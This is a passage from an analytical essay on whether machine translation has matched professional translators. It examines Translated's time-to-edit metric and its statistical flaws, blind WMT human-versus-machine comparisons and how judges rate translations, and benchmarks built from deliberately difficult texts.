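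Independent studies support this objection. *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023) draws on 90 million words of commercial work at the agency TranslateMedia. Editing speed fell as edit distance rose, but the correlation was only moderate (−0.37, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation). In *Assessing MT with measures of PE effort*, Alvarez-Vidal and Oliver (2023) compared the commercial engine DeepL with one they had trained themselves. Their engine scored better on five of six automatic measures, including BLEU, and DeepL scored better only on COMET. But when 18 translation students corrected a news article in Spanish, they typed about half as many keystrokes per word with DeepL's version.

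Trombetti links translation to AGI through the need for an accurate model of reality, and he also calls machine translation "a good predictor of what is coming next in AI". TNW gives the example of the transformer, a network design that researchers first developed for translation and that today's large language models use.

Editing time did not clearly reflect that advance, however. Translated expected TTE to drop whenever a new type of engine arrived, including the transformer, and was surprised to find a smooth decline instead. It thinks the gains were spread out because translators switched engines at different times. That is plausible, but someone watching only the TTE curve could not have told that translation researchers had just found the design that would change the rest of AI.

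Average correction times from production can also lag behind what machines can do when firms still use older technology. *2025 in Review and the Year Ahead* (2025), an industry blog post that recommends Translated's products, reports that language models had overtaken older translation engines in research but not yet in production. Many firms still used an older engine and had a language model polish its output, because rebuilding twenty-year-old workflows is expensive.

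### What the average leaves out

The most serious flaw in TTE is that Translated defines its goal by the time it takes to check a translation that needs no changes, but excludes those sentences from the machine's average.

An invented example shows the consequences. Take 100 sentences of equal length. Checking a correct one takes 1 second per word, a light correction takes 2 seconds in all and a heavy one takes 5. A better engine then produces correct translations of 40 sentences that used to need light correction:

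| | Old engine | Better engine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences needing no change | 20 | 60 |
| Sentences needing light correction | 50 | 10 |
| Sentences needing heavy correction | 30 | 30 |
| Average over all sentences | 2.7 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Average over edited sentences only | 3.1 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

The translators save time, yet the average over edited sentences rises by more than a second because it no longer includes the easy corrections. If the better engine had instead turned all 30 heavy corrections into light ones, the edited average would have fallen by 1.1 seconds and the true average by only 0.9. Averaging only the edited sentences can therefore hide progress or exaggerate it, depending on which sentences improve.

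*98*, an article by Phrase, which sells its own translation software, gives a similar example with five sentences. At first, three need edits, which take 6, 8 and 10 seconds. After the machine translation improves, only the 8- and 10-second edits are still needed. The average for edited sentences rises from 8 to 9 seconds, but the average for all five falls from 4.8 to 3.6. Phrase therefore includes untouched sentences in its statistics, though it counts them as taking no time, which is too generous because someone still has to read them.

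Translated's method discards sentences that translators leave unchanged, but these are too common to ignore. In Alvarez-Vidal and Oliver's experiment, the students left about a third of DeepL's sentences unchanged, compared with 2% to 6% of the other engine's. As a system improves, the method discards more of its best output.

The problem gets worse as machine translation approaches the goal. Edited sentences nearly always take longer than correct ones, because the editor has to check them and then change them. Suppose a machine gets 99 sentences in 100 right, each taking one second per word to check, and the last takes five seconds per word to check and correct. The true average would be 1.04 seconds per word, but if Translated strictly filters out unedited sentences, the published TTE would be 5. A perfect machine would have no TTE at all, so the indicator could miss the event it is meant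 to detect.

The ten-second cap also distorts the average, because a better engine can raise it. Suppose nine sentences take 2 seconds per word and a tenth takes 12. The cap excludes the tenth, leaving an average of 2. If a better engine cuts the tenth to 9 seconds, it falls under the cap and raises the average to 2.7. Some of the excluded sentences surely took so long because the translator took a break. Others were probably the hardest sentences, on which a machine is most likely to fall short of a professional.

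### How much depends on the translator and the language

For *DivEMT* (2022), researchers had 18 professionals translate the same English texts into six languages, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by correcting a machine. Three people worked in each language. Converted into seconds per source word, their speeds were:

| Target language | From scratch | Correcting Google Translate |
| --- | --- | --- |
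| Arabic | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Dutch | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Italian | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Turkish | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Ukrainian | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| Vietnamese | 5.9 | 4.6 |

Correcting machine output was faster than translating from scratch in every language, but it took more than twice as long in Ukrainian as in Dutch. The Turkish translators working from scratch were almost as fast as the Italian translators correcting machine output. Each language had three translators, so some of these gaps must be due to differences between individuals.

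*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether highlighting likely errors helps professionals correct machine translations into Italian and Dutch. The highlights affected speed less than the translators' own habits did, and people who were fast in a trial round stayed fast later. A statistical model accounted for 93% of the variation in editing times when it included who the translator was and which sentence they were editing, and 41% without that information. An average over 136,000 people smooths out such differences within a year, but it does not correct for gradual changes in who does the work or what texts they receive.

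Translated chose six well-resourced languages, which excludes languages like Ukrainian, but results differ a lot even among the six. In *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a study of banking texts, translators working from German produced 60% more words per hour into French but only 9% more into Italian when they had machine output to correct.

The TranslateMedia records show a similar spread in a much larger sample, covering 879 linguists and 11 language pairs from 2019 to mid-2021. On average, post-editing was 66% faster than human translation, but the difference ranged from 130% faster for French into English to 7% slower for English into Swedish. Extreme values can distort these averages. For English into Polish, post-editing looked 18% faster until Terribile excluded such values, one of which implied that somebody had corrected 9,721 words in an hour.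 In the remaining 89% of jobs, post-editing was on average slower than translating from scratch.

TranslateMedia's records can also be used to check the one-second threshold, because they include jobs in which a second linguist revised a human translation. The middle half of these jobs took 0.9 to 3.0 seconds per word (3,870 to 1,200 words an hour). That includes the time for making corrections, so one second is a reasonable guess at how long a flawless text takes to check. But the right number depends on the language. The middle half took 0.8 to 2.5 seconds per word for English into German and 1.3 to 4.2 for English into Italian, while Translated uses the same threshold for both. A fairer test would be to give the same translators machine and human versions of comparable texts, without saying which is which, and compare the times.

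Even equal correction times would not prove equal quality. Terribile found that revisers worked 38% faster on texts that colleagues had post-edited than on texts translated from scratch, though the agency required the same quality for both. She suggests that revisers may check post-edited texts less carefully, or that those texts may have been better or easier to begin with. If people do check machine-assisted text less carefully, a test based on checking time will favour the machine.

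### Effort and quality

Time to edit (TTE) can fall because machines improve or because translators let more errors through, since overlooking a mistake takes less time than finding and fixing it. Fluent errors of the kind Bar-Hillel warned about are the easiest to let through. Researchers can test how thoroughly translators check by planting mistakes, as Sarti and colleagues did with 13 critical errors, such as negated statements and inverted numbers.

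Translated also measures errors per thousand words (EPT), as marked by reviewers, to check whether translators are simply becoming careless. In 2022 it put EPT at about 50 for raw machine output, about 10 after review by one top translator, and about 5 after review by two. It reports that the EPT of delivered work did not change significantly over the years in which TTE fell. This counts against carelessness as the explanation, provided that the reviewers stayed equally strict.

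Editing times do not reliably reflect small differences in translation quality. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021), an English–Czech study, each additional BLEU point across all the systems was associated with 0.044 seconds *more* editing per word, perhaps partly because BLEU is an imperfect measure of quality. Large differences do have a visible effect, as the *DivEMT* translators were faster with Google Translate than with a clearly weaker open system in all six languages. Editing time is therefore better for tracking long-term improvement from poor output to good than for determining whether a machine has matched a top professional.

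Changes in the engine and the editor also make the long decline in correction time harder to interpret. The data start with Google's older statistical engine, continue with its neural engine and end with Translated's own ModernMT, which the company introduced in 2018 and nearly all its translators soon preferred. ModernMT learns from a translator's corrections during a job, so part of the later decline reflects corrections people had made a few sentences earlier. Translated argues that improvements to the editor, Matecat, had little effect because the time needed to check perfect translations stayed stable. That rules out a change that made reading faster, but not features that made corrections faster.

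Outsiders cannot settle these questions because the underlying records are private. Translated sells both human and machine translation, and gains publicity from a countdown to singularity. Its *Lara 3 Overview* (2026), a guide for corporate buyers, recommends asking what a vendor's business model rewards it for saying, and asking the same about the guide's own claims. This commercial motive is a reason to want the yearly averages recalculated with the unchanged sentences put back, though it does not make the figures wrong.

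### From seconds to errors

Translated brought its forecast forward in November 2024, when it launched Lara, a language model for translation. *Introducing Lara, a Breakthrough Translation AI System* (2024) defined "language singularity" by the time that top translators spend reviewing, as the company had defined singularity two years earlier. The company now expected to reach it in 2025 with a more powerful version of Lara. On the 2022 line, TTE would still have been about 1.4 seconds at the end of 2025.

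The evidence for the earlier date was a count of errors, not a new TTE figure. Translated's *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities* describes how Lara and human translators working without machine help translated chats, customer reviews and product descriptions. Some of the humans were from the middle of the company's rankings and others from the top 1%. Other professionals then marked errors without knowing who or what had produced each text. The company concluded that Lara made fewer errors than the median professional and was approaching the best. This design is much better than a TTE trend for comparing a machine with people, because it specifies the human baseline and hides the source of each translation from the reviewers.

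Translated's *The Power of Languages* (2024) reports an error rate of 2.4 per thousand words for Lara. Compared with the 2022 figures, this would mean raw machine output had gone from 50 errors to 2.4 in two years and was now cleaner than text reviewed by two professionals. Differences in the texts and in how errors were counted are a more likely explanation than a twentyfold improvement. Such low rates are also hard to measure. A sample of 10,000 words would contain about 24 errors, but chance alone could easily make that 14 or 34, so the measured rate could be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.4.

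Lara did less well in a second test from the same launch. Lara and three rival systems translated 300 English sentences from tourism, finance and technology into nine languages, and a translation passed if at least two of the three translators reviewing it found it suitable for professional use. Lara's translations passed 65% of the time, compared with 54% to 58% for Google Translate, DeepL and OpenAI's GPT-4o. At the first test's rate of 2.4 errors per thousand words, about 95% of 20-word sentences should contain no error. Some of the gap may arise because business texts are harder to translate than chats, and because reviewers can reject a sentence that has no outright mistake. Even so, the first test alone would suggest that Lara had nearly caught up with the best translators, when about a third of its translations failed the second.

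The year 2025 ended without an announcement that AI had reached language singularity. In June, Translated's *Introducing Lara V2* (2025) compared the new version only with the old one, and reviewers preferred the new one more often. In November the company released Lara Think, a slower model that reasons before it answers. Translated's *Toward Universal Understanding* (2025) describes it as "approaching single-pass human translation quality" for user-generated content in the most widely spoken languages. Single-pass human translation is a lower standard than the work of top professionals, which the 2024 forecast used. The description is also hard to reconcile with the claim a year earlier that Lara already beat the median professional on the same kind of text. Elsewhere Translated tells customers that Lara can "match the quality of top professional translators".

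By July 2026, Translated was no longer comparing its system with human translators. Its *Introducing Lara 3* (2026) tests the model against Google Translate, DeepL and two general-purpose models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. During training, Lara 3 produces several versions of a sentence, and an automatic judge built on professional reviewers' corrections marks which choices were good. For the tests, three professionals marked each output Good or Bad without knowing its source. One test used public texts from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, and another used 200 English business sentences translated into 21 languages. Lara 3 came first in both, and the company reports that it was 23 times as fast as Fable 5 at about a quarter of the cost.

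Translated's web page *The world's most reliable AI translator* reports that professionals rated 82% of Lara 3's output as "perfect". The test included no human translations, so it cannot show whether AI has matched top translators. Reviewers reject human work too, and the best professional might have scored 95% or 75%. The result does show which product a buyer should try first. The ratings also leave room for improvement, and in October the company released a reasoning version of Lara 3 that it says nearly halves the errors (Translated, 2026).

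None of these announcements gives a newer TTE average, but the company has not abandoned the measure. The *Lara 3 Overview* recommends that customers track both TTE and EPT, and Translated's customer guide, *Localization Efficiency Metrics*, still names one second per word as the singularity threshold. If the 2022 trend had continued, the average would have been about 1.2 seconds when Lara 3 came out, close enough to the goal to be worth advertising. The original forecast, for around 2027, is therefore still open, while the bolder one for 2025 failed by the company's own public record.

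### Translators' jobs

Trombetti predicts more work for human translators, although one might expect less if machines matched professionals. He told TNW that customers who use machine translation on a large scale also spend more on human translation, and his company forecast at least a tenfold rise in requests for professional work. The company also says that paying freelancers for words the machine has translated raised their pay by 25% on average.

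The economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared local labour markets in the United States and reported in 2025 that translators' employment had grown more slowly where people used Google Translate more. Their data run from 2010 to 2023, so most of the effect came from systems that nobody considered equal to a top professional. Employment is a poor measure of machine translation's quality, because cheap and adequate translation can replace paid work long before it is as good as a professional's, and new demand can keep translators busy after machines have caught up. The volume of machine translation is no better as a measure. *2025 in Review and the Year Ahead* cites an estimate by the market research firm CSA Research that machines already do 99% of all translation, but the same post maintains that AI has not solved translation even for French and Spanish.

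## Blind comparisons of machine and human translations

In a blind comparison, people rate machine and human translations of the same texts without knowing who or what produced them. This is a more direct test than correction times or employment figures. If the judges find no reliable difference in quality, researchers call the result *parity*. Since 2018, judges in such tests have rated machines level with professionals, then below them, and more recently above them in many languages. Some of these changes came from better machines, and others from different judges or texts.

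### Microsoft's announcement in 2018

In March 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached parity with professional translators on Chinese news translated into English. They defined parity on a set of texts as no statistically significant difference between the scores people give the machine's translations and the scores they give human ones.

The team used 2,001 sentences from the 2017 campaign of the WMT conference. Professionals translated the sentences from scratch. Bilingual crowd workers then read each Chinese sentence beside a single English translation and rated the translation from 0 to 100. The best version of the system averaged 69.0 and the professionals averaged 68.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The system also scored significantly higher than crowd-sourced translations by non-professionals.

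A test can meet this definition simply by being too weak to detect a difference. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. With *n* ratings for each side, the standard error of the gap between the two averages is

25 × √(2/*n*)

and the gap has to be about twice that size to count as significant. With 200 ratings a side, the standard error is 2.5 points, so judges who really preferred the human translations by 3 points would usually fail to show it. With 5,000 ratings a side, a gap of 1 point would be enough. Small or noisy tests are therefore more likely to find parity than large, careful ones.

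### Whole articles, expert judges and original texts

Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk were one of two groups that re-examined Microsoft's translations later in 2018. They showed professional translators a machine and a human translation side by side and asked which was better. Some translators saw single sentences and others saw whole articles. All the texts came from the part of the test set that Chinese journalists had originally written in Chinese.

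| What the judges compared | Preferred the machine | No preference | Preferred the human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Accuracy of whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency of single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency of whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The machine's lead in the accuracy of single sentences was small enough to be due to chance, which agrees with Microsoft's result. When raters from the same profession judged whole articles, they rated the human translations clearly higher. One article was about a service that the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine gave it several names, including "Twitter Move Car" and "WeChat mobile". Each name might be acceptable in a single sentence, but a reader of the article would not know that they all referred to the same service.

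Antonio Toral and colleagues looked at where the source texts came from. About half of the 2,001 "Chinese" sentences were English news that had been translated into Chinese for an earlier test, so Microsoft's system was translating them back into English. This is easier than translating original Chinese, because translated text tends to be simpler and to keep traces of the language it came from. Judges ranked the human translations above Microsoft's on the sentences originally written in Chinese, but found no clear difference on those originally written in English. Professional translators saw a wider gap between human and machine than other judges did, and agreed with one another more often.

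Neither group had changed the machine's translations. In 2020 members of both groups jointly recommended that tests of parity use professional translators as judges, evaluate whole documents, check fluency separately and use texts in their original language. WMT now uses source texts that people wrote in their own language and shows judges several segments of a document together.

### How judges score a translation

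Most recent WMT rankings rely on one of two methods. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error, classify it by type and call it major or minor. A formula then turns the errors into a score. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, use a simple version, five times the number of major errors plus the number of minor ones. Suppose a translated medicine leaflet has lost the word "not" and changed 15 mg to 50 mg, and also contains three clumsy phrases. The first two mistakes are major and the clumsy phrases are minor, so the score is

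5 × 2 + 3 = 13

A lower score is better. A translation with no major errors and nine clumsy phrases would score 9 and win, even if it were more tiresome to read. WMT's formula also weights types of error differently, and WMT prints the scores as negative numbers so that higher is better.

Error Span Annotation (ESA) takes less time. Judges mark major and minor errors without classifying them by type, then score the whole segment from 0 to 100, where 0 means no meaning is preserved, 33 some, 66 most, and 100 means the translation is perfect. The ranking uses this score instead of a count of errors. Marking the errors first should make judges score more carefully than they would from a general impression.

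Popov and colleagues argue that both methods favour accuracy over good writing. Most major errors are errors of meaning, and the ESA instructions define quality by how much of the meaning survives. An accurate machine translation in stiff prose therefore loses few points.

### Human translations lose first place

WMT's judges rate the *human reference*, the translation made by a hired translator, alongside the machines' entries. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, collected the places these references took in the MQM campaigns of 2022 to 2024:

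| Year | Languages | Place of the human reference | Reference segments with an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | English–German | 1st and 3rd of 16 (two references) | 30% |
| 2022 | English–Russian | 1st of 16 | 41% |
| 2022 | English–Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86% |
| 2023 | English–German | 1st of 13 | 59% |
| 2023 | Hebrew–English | 1st of 13 | 30% |
| 2023 | Chinese–English | 12th of 16 | 87% |
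| 2024 | English–German | 6th and 9th of 19 (two references) | 42% |
| 2024 | English–Spanish | 8th of 15 | 19% |
| 2024 | Japanese–Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 32% |

Human references came first in five of the six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three in 2024. Careless reference translators probably do not fully explain the change. Judges found errors in only 19% of the Spanish reference's segments, the lowest share in the table, yet seven machines ranked above it. These shares are hard to compare between campaigns because the judges and texts changed. The winning English–Chinese reference of 2022 had errors in 86% of its segments, but three judges marked each segment, which increases the number of errors found.

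By 2025 the WMT organisers thought their texts had become too easy to separate the best systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes how they chose harder ones. A program predicted from the source text alone how well each paragraph would be translated. The organisers kept the documents with the lowest average predictions and removed any that were garbled. They did this for news, social media posts and speech, but had too little material to do it for literature. People then rated only the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most. These steps select texts that are hard for machines but not necessarily for people, so they may have slightly favoured the human translators.

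Teams submitted 36 systems, and the organisers added 24 more, including commercial language models. People rated about 20 entries in each of 16 language pairs, using Error Span Annotation for 14 pairs and Multidimensional Quality Metrics for the other two. The organisers put entries in the same cluster when the ratings could not reliably separate them. Fifteen pairs included a human reference translation, which was in the winning cluster in six of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine system, alone or tied, in 14 of the 16 pairs, and matched or beat the human reference in ten.

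These are the scores for the 13 pairs that had both ESA ratings and a human reference:

| Languages | Human reference | Best machine | Human lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English–Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | +9.9 |
| English–Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | +4.3 |
| English–Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | +3.4 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | +1.5 |
| English–Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | −0.2 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | −2.3 |
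| Czech–Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | −2.8 |
| English–Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | −3.0 |
| English–Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | −4.2 |
| English–Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | −5.5 |
| English–Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | −6.3 |
| Czech–German | 82.8 | 90.7 | −7.9 |
| English–Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | −12.9 |

In the two MQM pairs, the human reference won outright for Japanese–Chinese and shared the winning cluster with two machines for English–Korean.

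The human translators and judges differed between language pairs, so the last column does not simply rank how well machines handle each language. A different sponsor paid for the human translations in each pair, and several agencies supplied them. The Icelandic judges worked for a national language institute and had up to 25 years of translation experience, while the Russian judges were high-performing members of a paid online crowd. A tie can also mean that both translations were bad. In Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, Gemini finished just ahead of the human reference, but judges considered both nearly worthless.

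The results by type of text also need careful interpretation. In the eleven languages other than Maasai for which judges used ESA to rate translations from English, the best entry, human or machine, averaged 94.5 on literature, 89.0 on social media, 87.5 on news and 82.8 on speech. Literature scored highest, although people usually expect machines to translate it badly. However, the English source was two chapters of one amateur story from a fan fiction site, which the organisers had not selected for difficulty. They also point out that a method based on marking errors can give a high score to a translation that has no mistakes but loses the author's voice. Speech scored lowest, probably because systems received automatic transcripts full of errors, while judges compared the translations with the original video.

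### How closely the judges read

The WMT25 judges for English–Ukrainian spent an average of 0.3 seconds per source word on each translation. People usually read silently at about 240 words a minute, or 0.25 seconds a word, and these judges had two texts to read and errors to mark, so they can hardly have read both closely. The judges for Chinese and Russian took 1.5 seconds per word.

Kocmi and colleagues also had all the judges for each language rate the same translations to see how far they agreed. The average correlation between two judges, where 1 would be perfect agreement, ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, and was 0.23 for Chinese. Slower judges did not agree more than faster ones. When agreement is low, a ranking depends heavily on who did the rating. Even judges who agree may be wrong, since they can share the same habits.

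A researcher with translation experience found such problems in the Serbian results after re-marking 40 documents in nine versions. The official judges had missed words that do not exist in Serbian and had marked correct passages as wrong. In the new marking, Gemini still made fewer errors than the human translator, but the human no longer trailed the next-best machines. The researcher also marked passages that departed from the original wording to say the same thing in natural Serbian, which earn no extra credit in the official scores. These made up 4.2% of the human translation, about 3.5% of Gemini's and around 1% or less of most other machines' output. The highest share, 5.7%, came from GemTrans, a middle-ranked system that made many grammatical errors.

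Popov and colleagues tested what happens when judges are more expert and have plenty of time. They recruited 13 professional translators and linguists to re-rate English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 campaign, including the human reference and the output of the seven highest-rated machines. The experts used a new method called RATE, grading each error from 1 to 5 and scoring accuracy and fluency separately. A larger group of the company's own evaluators, fluent in English but not necessarily trained as translators, rated the same texts using ESA.

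The averages per segment show how much the judges mattered. Applying the "five times major plus minor" rule to them gives the last column:

| Judges | Median time per translation | Major errors | Minor errors | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMT judges | 34 seconds | 0.22 | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| In-house evaluators | 2 minutes 28 seconds | 1.68 | 1.66 | 10.1 |
| Expert linguists | 6 minutes 19 seconds | 1.74 | 2.59 | 11.3 |

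The experts thus judged the same translations to be seven times as bad as the WMT judges did. Most of the difference is between the first two rows, where both groups of judges used ESA, so the new method cannot be the main cause. The study does not show how much of the remaining difference comes from expertise, because the experts also used a different method.

The experts marked 90% of the errors that the WMT judges marked, but the WMT judges marked only 21% of the errors that the experts marked. The 90% figure is somewhat inflated because the calculation counts full agreement wherever the WMT judges marked nothing. The 21% figure is more worrying for anyone using the official ratings to establish parity.

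### Accurate machines and fluent people

The separate scores for accuracy and fluency, each out of 100, reveal a difference that a single score hides. These are the results for the human reference and the three machines that scored highest on accuracy:

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human reference | 80.8 | 87.1 | 83.9 |
| Dubformer | 83.7 | 84.1 | 83.9 |
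| Claude 3.5 | 82.4 | 78.8 | 80.6 |
| GPT-4 | 78.1 | 74.8 | 76.5 |

Popov and colleagues conclude that the best machines may have surpassed human translators in accuracy while still lagging in fluency. Only two of the seven machines beat the reference on accuracy, and none beat it on fluency. Many people would expect the opposite, because they think of language models as writing smoothly and getting facts wrong.

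Dubformer, built by a company that dubs videos, tied with the human on the average score only because the average gives accuracy and fluency equal weight. If accuracy has weight *w*, the human's overall score is 80.81*w* + 87.08(1 − *w*) and Dubformer's is 83.65*w* + 84.08(1 − *w*), which are equal when *w* is about 0.51. The machine is therefore the better choice for a buyer who cares mostly about accuracy, as in a safety manual, and the human for one who cares mostly about fluency, as in an advertisement.

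The original WMT ratings of this sample did not distinguish the human reference from six of the seven machines, so all six had reached parity by Microsoft's 2018 definition. The experts' overall scores put the same eight translations at seven distinct levels, so most of the earlier ties had come from hurried judging. However, when the experts counted errors by the MQM rule, Dubformer and Claude 3.5 both scored better than the reference. The study covers one language pair and machines from 2024, so it cannot show whether newer systems have closed the gap in fluency.

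### The 2026 campaign

WMT26 (2026) planned to have people compare translations of the same text, and to count a failure to follow instructions, such as a request for a formal tone, as a translation error. The organisers also changed how they handled human references. They encouraged reference translators to post-edit machine output, and they left many language pairs without a human reference.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) presents the team's own ranking of 44 entries, separate from the official one, based on the human ratings that the organisers had released by 2 September. Human translation from scratch came first. Post-edited translation came second or eighth, depending on how the team averaged the scores.

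The averaging method affects the ranking because documents contain different numbers of rated segments. Each spoken document counts as one segment, while a piece of software text can have as many as 37. For the team's own entry, speech made up 20% of the rated segments but 66% of the documents. Averaging over segments therefore gives most of the weight to written text, while averaging over documents gives most of it to speech. The human post-editors did well on speech, so averaging over documents moved them from eighth to second on the same ratings.

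The choice of languages may explain much of the apparent reversal of the trend since 2024 that put human translation in first place. Human translations were available for only six of the 16 pairs that Kanojia and colleagues analysed, while the machines' averages covered more pairs. The six included Icelandic, Estonian and Japanese, where the human reference had also won in 2025, but not Russian, Ukrainian or Chinese as target languages, where machines had won. Kanojia and colleagues treat the ranking as descriptive because judges rated different entries on different parts of the test set.

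Their own entry, PseudoRef, allows a fairer comparison. It consists of machine translations that the team chose with the help of automatic quality scores. On the segments where judges rated both, PseudoRef scored 5.7 points below human translation from scratch and 5.8 below post-edited translation. In the same six language pairs, it scored about 5.3 points below the average of six leading machines, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which puts people and the leading machines within about half a point of each other. When scores are averaged by document, PseudoRef trails the two kinds of human translation by 11.3 and 12.7 points and the machines by about 8.8, so people come out some 2.5 to 4 points ahead. These estimates are rough because the human and machine comparisons do not cover exactly the same segments. People and the leading machines appear close overall, though people still seem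 to have an advantage on speech.

PseudoRef also shows why these comparisons need human judges. An early version of its selection program chose about 145 translations in the wrong language out of 3,277, mostly fluent Russian or Ukrainian where the task called for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. After the team fixed that, the program still overrated TranslateGemma. The automatic score ranked it above GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but people gave its selected translations an average of 54 out of 100, compared with 79 and 81 for the other two. In 2025, the system Shy-hunyuan-MT similarly led the automatic rankings in all but one language pair, but human judges placed it considerably lower. Its developers had trained it using the same kinds of automatic score.

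Errors in human reference translations can also distort automatic scores. Kim and colleagues replaced names in the references, for example changing the painter Vicente Siso to Pablo Picasso, and then rescored unchanged machine translations against them. The most robust of the five measures that use a reference still gave a higher score with the wrong name in the reference in 23% of cases. The widely used chrF, which compares strings of characters, did so in 98%.

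### Beating one hired translator

A human reference is usually the work of whichever translator or agency the organisers hired. The Chinese–English reference of 2023 finished 12th of 16, behind eleven machines, but this is weak evidence of how those machines compare with good translators. In the 2022 English–German campaign, two human references for the same texts finished first and third, with a machine second.

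A machine that translated better than 70% of professionals would have a 70% chance of beating one picked at random, but only a 17% chance (0.7 to the power of 5) of beating all of five picked at random. To have an even chance of beating all five, it would need to be better than 87% of the profession.

WMT does not test machines against the best translators. Kocmi and colleagues note that professionals produce its reference translations, but that these may not get the extra checking given to a published novel or a sworn legal translation. The company Translated compared its system with translators in the top 1% of its own ranking, but only on short, informal texts. Its forecast concerns top professionals, so a machine could keep winning at WMT without fulfilling it.

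Whether machines have reached parity therefore depends on the judges, the time they have, the texts and the human translators used for comparison. In 2018, crowd workers reading single sentences of Chinese news found parity. By 2024, professional judges ranked the best machines above agency translators in all three language pairs of the MQM campaign, but experts who spent six minutes on each Russian segment still preferred the human's prose. In Icelandic, the best machine of 2025 scored ten points below the human translation. Someone who chooses among these tests after seeing the results can date parity to 2018, 2024 or some future year.

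## Translation tests built from difficult texts and rare languages

A system can match professionals on average and still make mistakes that a competent translator would avoid, because the test contains many easy sentences and few hard ones. The organisers of WMT26 warn that seriously misleading mistakes can become "hidden in the average". *TACTICS* (2026) attributes the problem to how people build test sets, because texts taken from news sites or Wikipedia may not contain the features on which systems differ.

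Bar-Hillel thought translation was hard because of the few sentences that require knowledge of the world. A system's results on those sentences are better evidence of such knowledge than its overall average, so they matter more when translation is used as an indicator of general capability. They matter little to someone who wants the gist of a news report.

### The Last Translation Benchmark

Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Last Translation Benchmark*, assembled 3,456 examples that defeat leading systems. About 300 contributors wrote them between May and September 2026, in 109 languages. Most are short texts of about 20 words, and nearly three quarters call for a translation into English. Each example goes through these steps:

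1. A contributor writes a text in one language and translates it into another.
2. Up to ten systems translate the same text.
3. The contributor looks for their mistakes and writes one or more rules that any correct translation must satisfy.
4. A language model checks every translation against every rule. The example qualifies only if the contributor's own translation passes and no more than two systems pass.
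5. A second contributor, fluent in the relevant languages, checks that the mistakes matter and that an expert translator could avoid them.

One contributor chose the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" for translation into Czech. The usual Czech word for a nurse, *sestra*, also means "sister" and implies a woman. Only men can hold a men's record, so these nurses must be men, and the translator needs a different noun. The words for "two" and "new" must also be masculine. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a form of *sestra*. The contributor wrote *dva noví zdravotníci*, "two new health workers".

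The rule for this example forbids *sestra* and similar words that imply the nurses are women. Checking a translation against this rule is much easier than translating, since a model that missed the nurses' sex can still detect a particular word. But the rule covers only one problem, so the contributor's version passes even though "health workers" is vaguer than "nurses".

Zouhar and colleagues tested 29 systems on 911 of the texts, chosen partly for their difficulty. The table shows some of the results, judged by Gemma 4, an open model from Google. In the middle column, Gemma applied the rules. In the last, it rated general quality from 0 to 100 without seeing the rules.

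| Translator | Texts that passed every rule | Quality rating without rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human contributors | 99.1% | 78.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.7% | 83.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 87.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 18.0% | 80.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.7% | 80.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.4% | 77.5 |
| Google Translate | 2.9% | 61.8 |
| Lara | 2.3% | 71.0 |

Without the rules, Gemma rated GPT-5.6 Sol nine points above the human contributors, although Sol had failed about two thirds of the texts. Lara passed about one text in 43, although its maker, Translated, tells customers it can match top professionals. The 29 systems did not include Anthropic's Fable 5, so the best score available in September 2026 may have been higher than 44%.

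Most failures occurred because the systems did not detect that the obvious translation was wrong, although they usually had the words and grammar for a correct one. When Zouhar and colleagues showed language models the rules before they translated, the average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%, though some rules practically give the answer away, for example by saying that *babka* here means a pastry. When the models had to write their own rules first, the average rose only to 13%. Detecting a problem that nobody has pointed out is useful in almost any job, so this weakness may well extend beyond translation.

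In other cases the models misinterpreted the original. In Hindi, a "nineteen-twenty difference" between two options means that they are practically the same. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the numbers when they translated the phrase into English and into Czech. Because the error appeared in both languages, it probably came from misinterpreting the Hindi idiom.

### Slang, technical terms and gender

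For WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues invited outside teams to "help us break LLMs" (large language models) with specialised tests, and six took part. *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025* (Manakhimova, Kulinovskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading systems on 465 problems like those used to train professional translators. The best systems often rephrased naturally where a word-for-word translation would have sounded wrong. But they also made typical beginners' mistakes, such as carrying over English word order, misusing verb forms and translating set phrases too rigidly.

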